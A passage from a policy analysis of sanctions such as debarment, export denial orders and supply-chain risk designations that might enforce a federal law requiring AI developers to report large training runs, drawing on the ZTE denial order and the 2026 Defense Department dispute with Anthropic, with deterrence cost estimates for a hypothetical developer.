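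Agencies can continue existing contracts with a debarred company, and an agency head can approve a new one by giving a compelling reason in writing. The debarring official can also settle the matter with an administrative agreement, in which the company promises reforms and stays eligible for contracts. Other contractors normally can't give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000, except for off-the-shelf products. A developer might argue that its ordinary commercial model qualifies as off-the-shelf.

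Congress should make failure to file a training report a specific ground for debarment, because a developer would dispute whether not reporting was serious enough to fall under the catch-all ground. The debarment regulation already has specific grounds for unpaid taxes above $10,000 and false "Made in America" labels. The best model is the certification that contractors make about arms control violations, since a false certification can lead to debarment for at least two years. A developer bidding for federal work could certify that it had filed every required training report.

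### ZTE's denial order

A denial order bars a company from taking part in exports of American goods, software and technology, and bars anyone else from supplying the company with them. It can also forbid others to install, repair or test equipment the company already has, as the law firm Steptoe explained in discussing the order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment.

ZTE illegally supplied American technology to Iran and deleted records to hide the sales. In March 2017 it agreed to a combined civil and criminal penalty of $1.19 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). It had to pay at least $892 million of this and accept an independent monitor, according to Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018). BIS also imposed a seven-year denial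 order but suspended it on the condition that ZTE keep to the settlement and commit no more export violations.

ZTE then admitted to lying to BIS. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, ZTE made false statements in letters of November 2016 and July 2017 about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. JD Supra reported that ZTE had not carried out the discipline it described and had paid many of the employees their full bonuses. BIS activated the denial order on April 15, 2018. ZTE (2018) protested that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and handed over more than 132,000 pages of documents.

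On May 9, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It could not make many of its products without American chips and software. Four days later, President Trump wrote that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company "back into business, fast".

The Commerce Department announced a replacement deal in June. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior leadership, and fund a compliance team, chosen by BIS, for ten years. It also accepted a new ten-year suspended denial order. BIS lifted the old order on July 13, after 89 days. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final defense bill.

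The ZTE case is especially relevant to a reporting law because BIS activated the denial order over false statements to a regulator, not new illegal sales. It shows that such an order can shut down a large company within weeks. But the damage was so great that it became a diplomatic problem, and the president intervened. ZTE still paid heavily, so the threat had some value, but another large company could reasonably expect to negotiate an end to its own order.

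An American developer is less exposed to a denial order than ZTE was, because it buys its chips in the United States and such an order does not normally stop domestic purchases. The order would stop the developer from sending model weights or chips to data centers abroad. It is less clear whether the order would stop foreign customers from using a model on American servers, since BIS has not traditionally treated remote access as an export.

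Export restrictions can reach further in practice. In June 2026, they led Anthropic to shut off two models for all its customers. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

### What would each sanction cost?

Federal work brings in little of a large developer's revenue. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, signed in July 2025, was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Mint reported that Anthropic told investors government agency contracts accounted for less than 1 percent of its annual revenue. Civilian agencies could get its Claude models for $1 per user under a deal running to the end of October, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*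 (2026). Losing that deal would cost Anthropic almost nothing at first, although it might lose a chance to charge more later.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with $65 billion in annual revenue earns 1 percent of it from federal contracts and 40 percent from foreign customers, with a 20 percent profit on both. The table assumes that a denial order would stop all its foreign sales.

| Sanction | Lost profit | Expected loss at 25% detection |
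|---|---|---|
| Debarment for three years | $390 million | $98 million |
| Denial order lifted after 89 days, as ZTE's was | $1.3 billion | $317 million |
| Denial order for seven years | $36 billion | $9.1 billion |

Debarment would deter this developer if it gained $50 million by hiding a run. If it gained $500 million, neither debarment nor the 89-day order would be enough. Only the seven-year order would deter it, and that would cost the developer 73 times the gain. These figures leave out customers who never return, and the developer might also have to keep paying for idle chips.

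The cost of debarment depends heavily on how the company is organized. Debarment covers all of a company's divisions unless the debarring official limits it, so a cloud company that hid a training run could lose its government cloud business as well as its AI contracts. Officials would probably limit the decision to the AI division, if only because many agencies store their data with the company.

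### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department tried to exclude Anthropic, though not for failing to report. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

In late February and early March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, according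 to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The government relied on two supply-chain statutes that are separate from the debarment rules, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. One statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's record "slim" and ruled that the department had misused this statute. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

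The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers risks from "any person". On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under it, 2–1. The court held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent and that the department's failure to give the required notice was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

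In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive branch.

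If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, an administration might prefer the supply-chain statute to debarment, because the statute lets it act first and hear the company's objections later. But the statute would apply to a hidden training run only if the run produced a model that the government uses, since a model it has never bought can't endanger its systems. Debarment is also fairer for a reporting failure, because the developer learns what it is accused of and can correct the problem by filing.

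Anthropic claims the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that figure, and the original ban was much wider than an ordinary debarment. Investors do not seem to have been very worried, since they put $81.3 billion into the company's stock offering in November.

### Would agencies carry out the threat?

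The Defense Department had trouble giving up Claude, which was built into Maven, its main platform for organizing intelligence. Hegseth had announced that the department would stop using Anthropic's models by the end of August, but it kept using them after that for intelligence work and operations against Iran, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Rozenshtein found the department's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a risk.

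The department did stop using Anthropic's AI about eight months after the dispute began, as it confirmed to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Dependence therefore delayed the exclusion but did not prevent it. The department had alternatives, however, under contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. If two or three of the leading developers broke a reporting law at the same time, agencies could hardly exclude them all.

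Hegseth was also personally committed to the fight. An ordinary agency head has much less reason to disrupt her own department over a developer's failure to report to the Commerce Department, and the rules let her approve an exception. If the hypothetical developer thought there was an 80 percent chance that agencies would keep buying, its expected loss from debarment would fall from $98 million to about $20 million.

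### Smaller sanctions that officials might use

Barring a developer from new awards only is easier to carry out because no agency has to remove a system it already uses. Debarment mostly works this way. Agencies can let existing contracts run but need a compelling reason to extend them or add work, so the pressure on the developer grows as its contracts expire. A developer with three years left on a large contract might feel little effect at first.

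A suspended denial order would be more credible if it took effect in stages. ZTE's order went straight to an almost complete ban. An order for an AI developer could block exports of new models for 30 days after a first false or missing report, and extend to existing models only if the developer still refused to file. Congress could also require the president to publish the reasons for lifting an order early. This would not prevent a political deal, but it would make one more embarrassing.

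**Losing access to government computing** would matter little to the largest developers, which have far more chips than an agency is likely to lend them. It would hurt a start-up or university laboratory more, but few of those train models above 10^26 operations. The government could apply more pressure through leases of federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers, and a lease there could require timely training reports. The government shouldn't end a lease over one late notice, but it could refuse permission to expand the site until the developer files.

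An administrative agreement would often be the best choice for a supplier that agencies can't easily replace. The developer could keep its contracts if it filed its overdue reports and paid an outside auditor to recount its training runs for three years. Officials can also debar an individual executive who took part in the violation or had reason to know about it, so they could exclude whoever hid the run and still buy the company's models.
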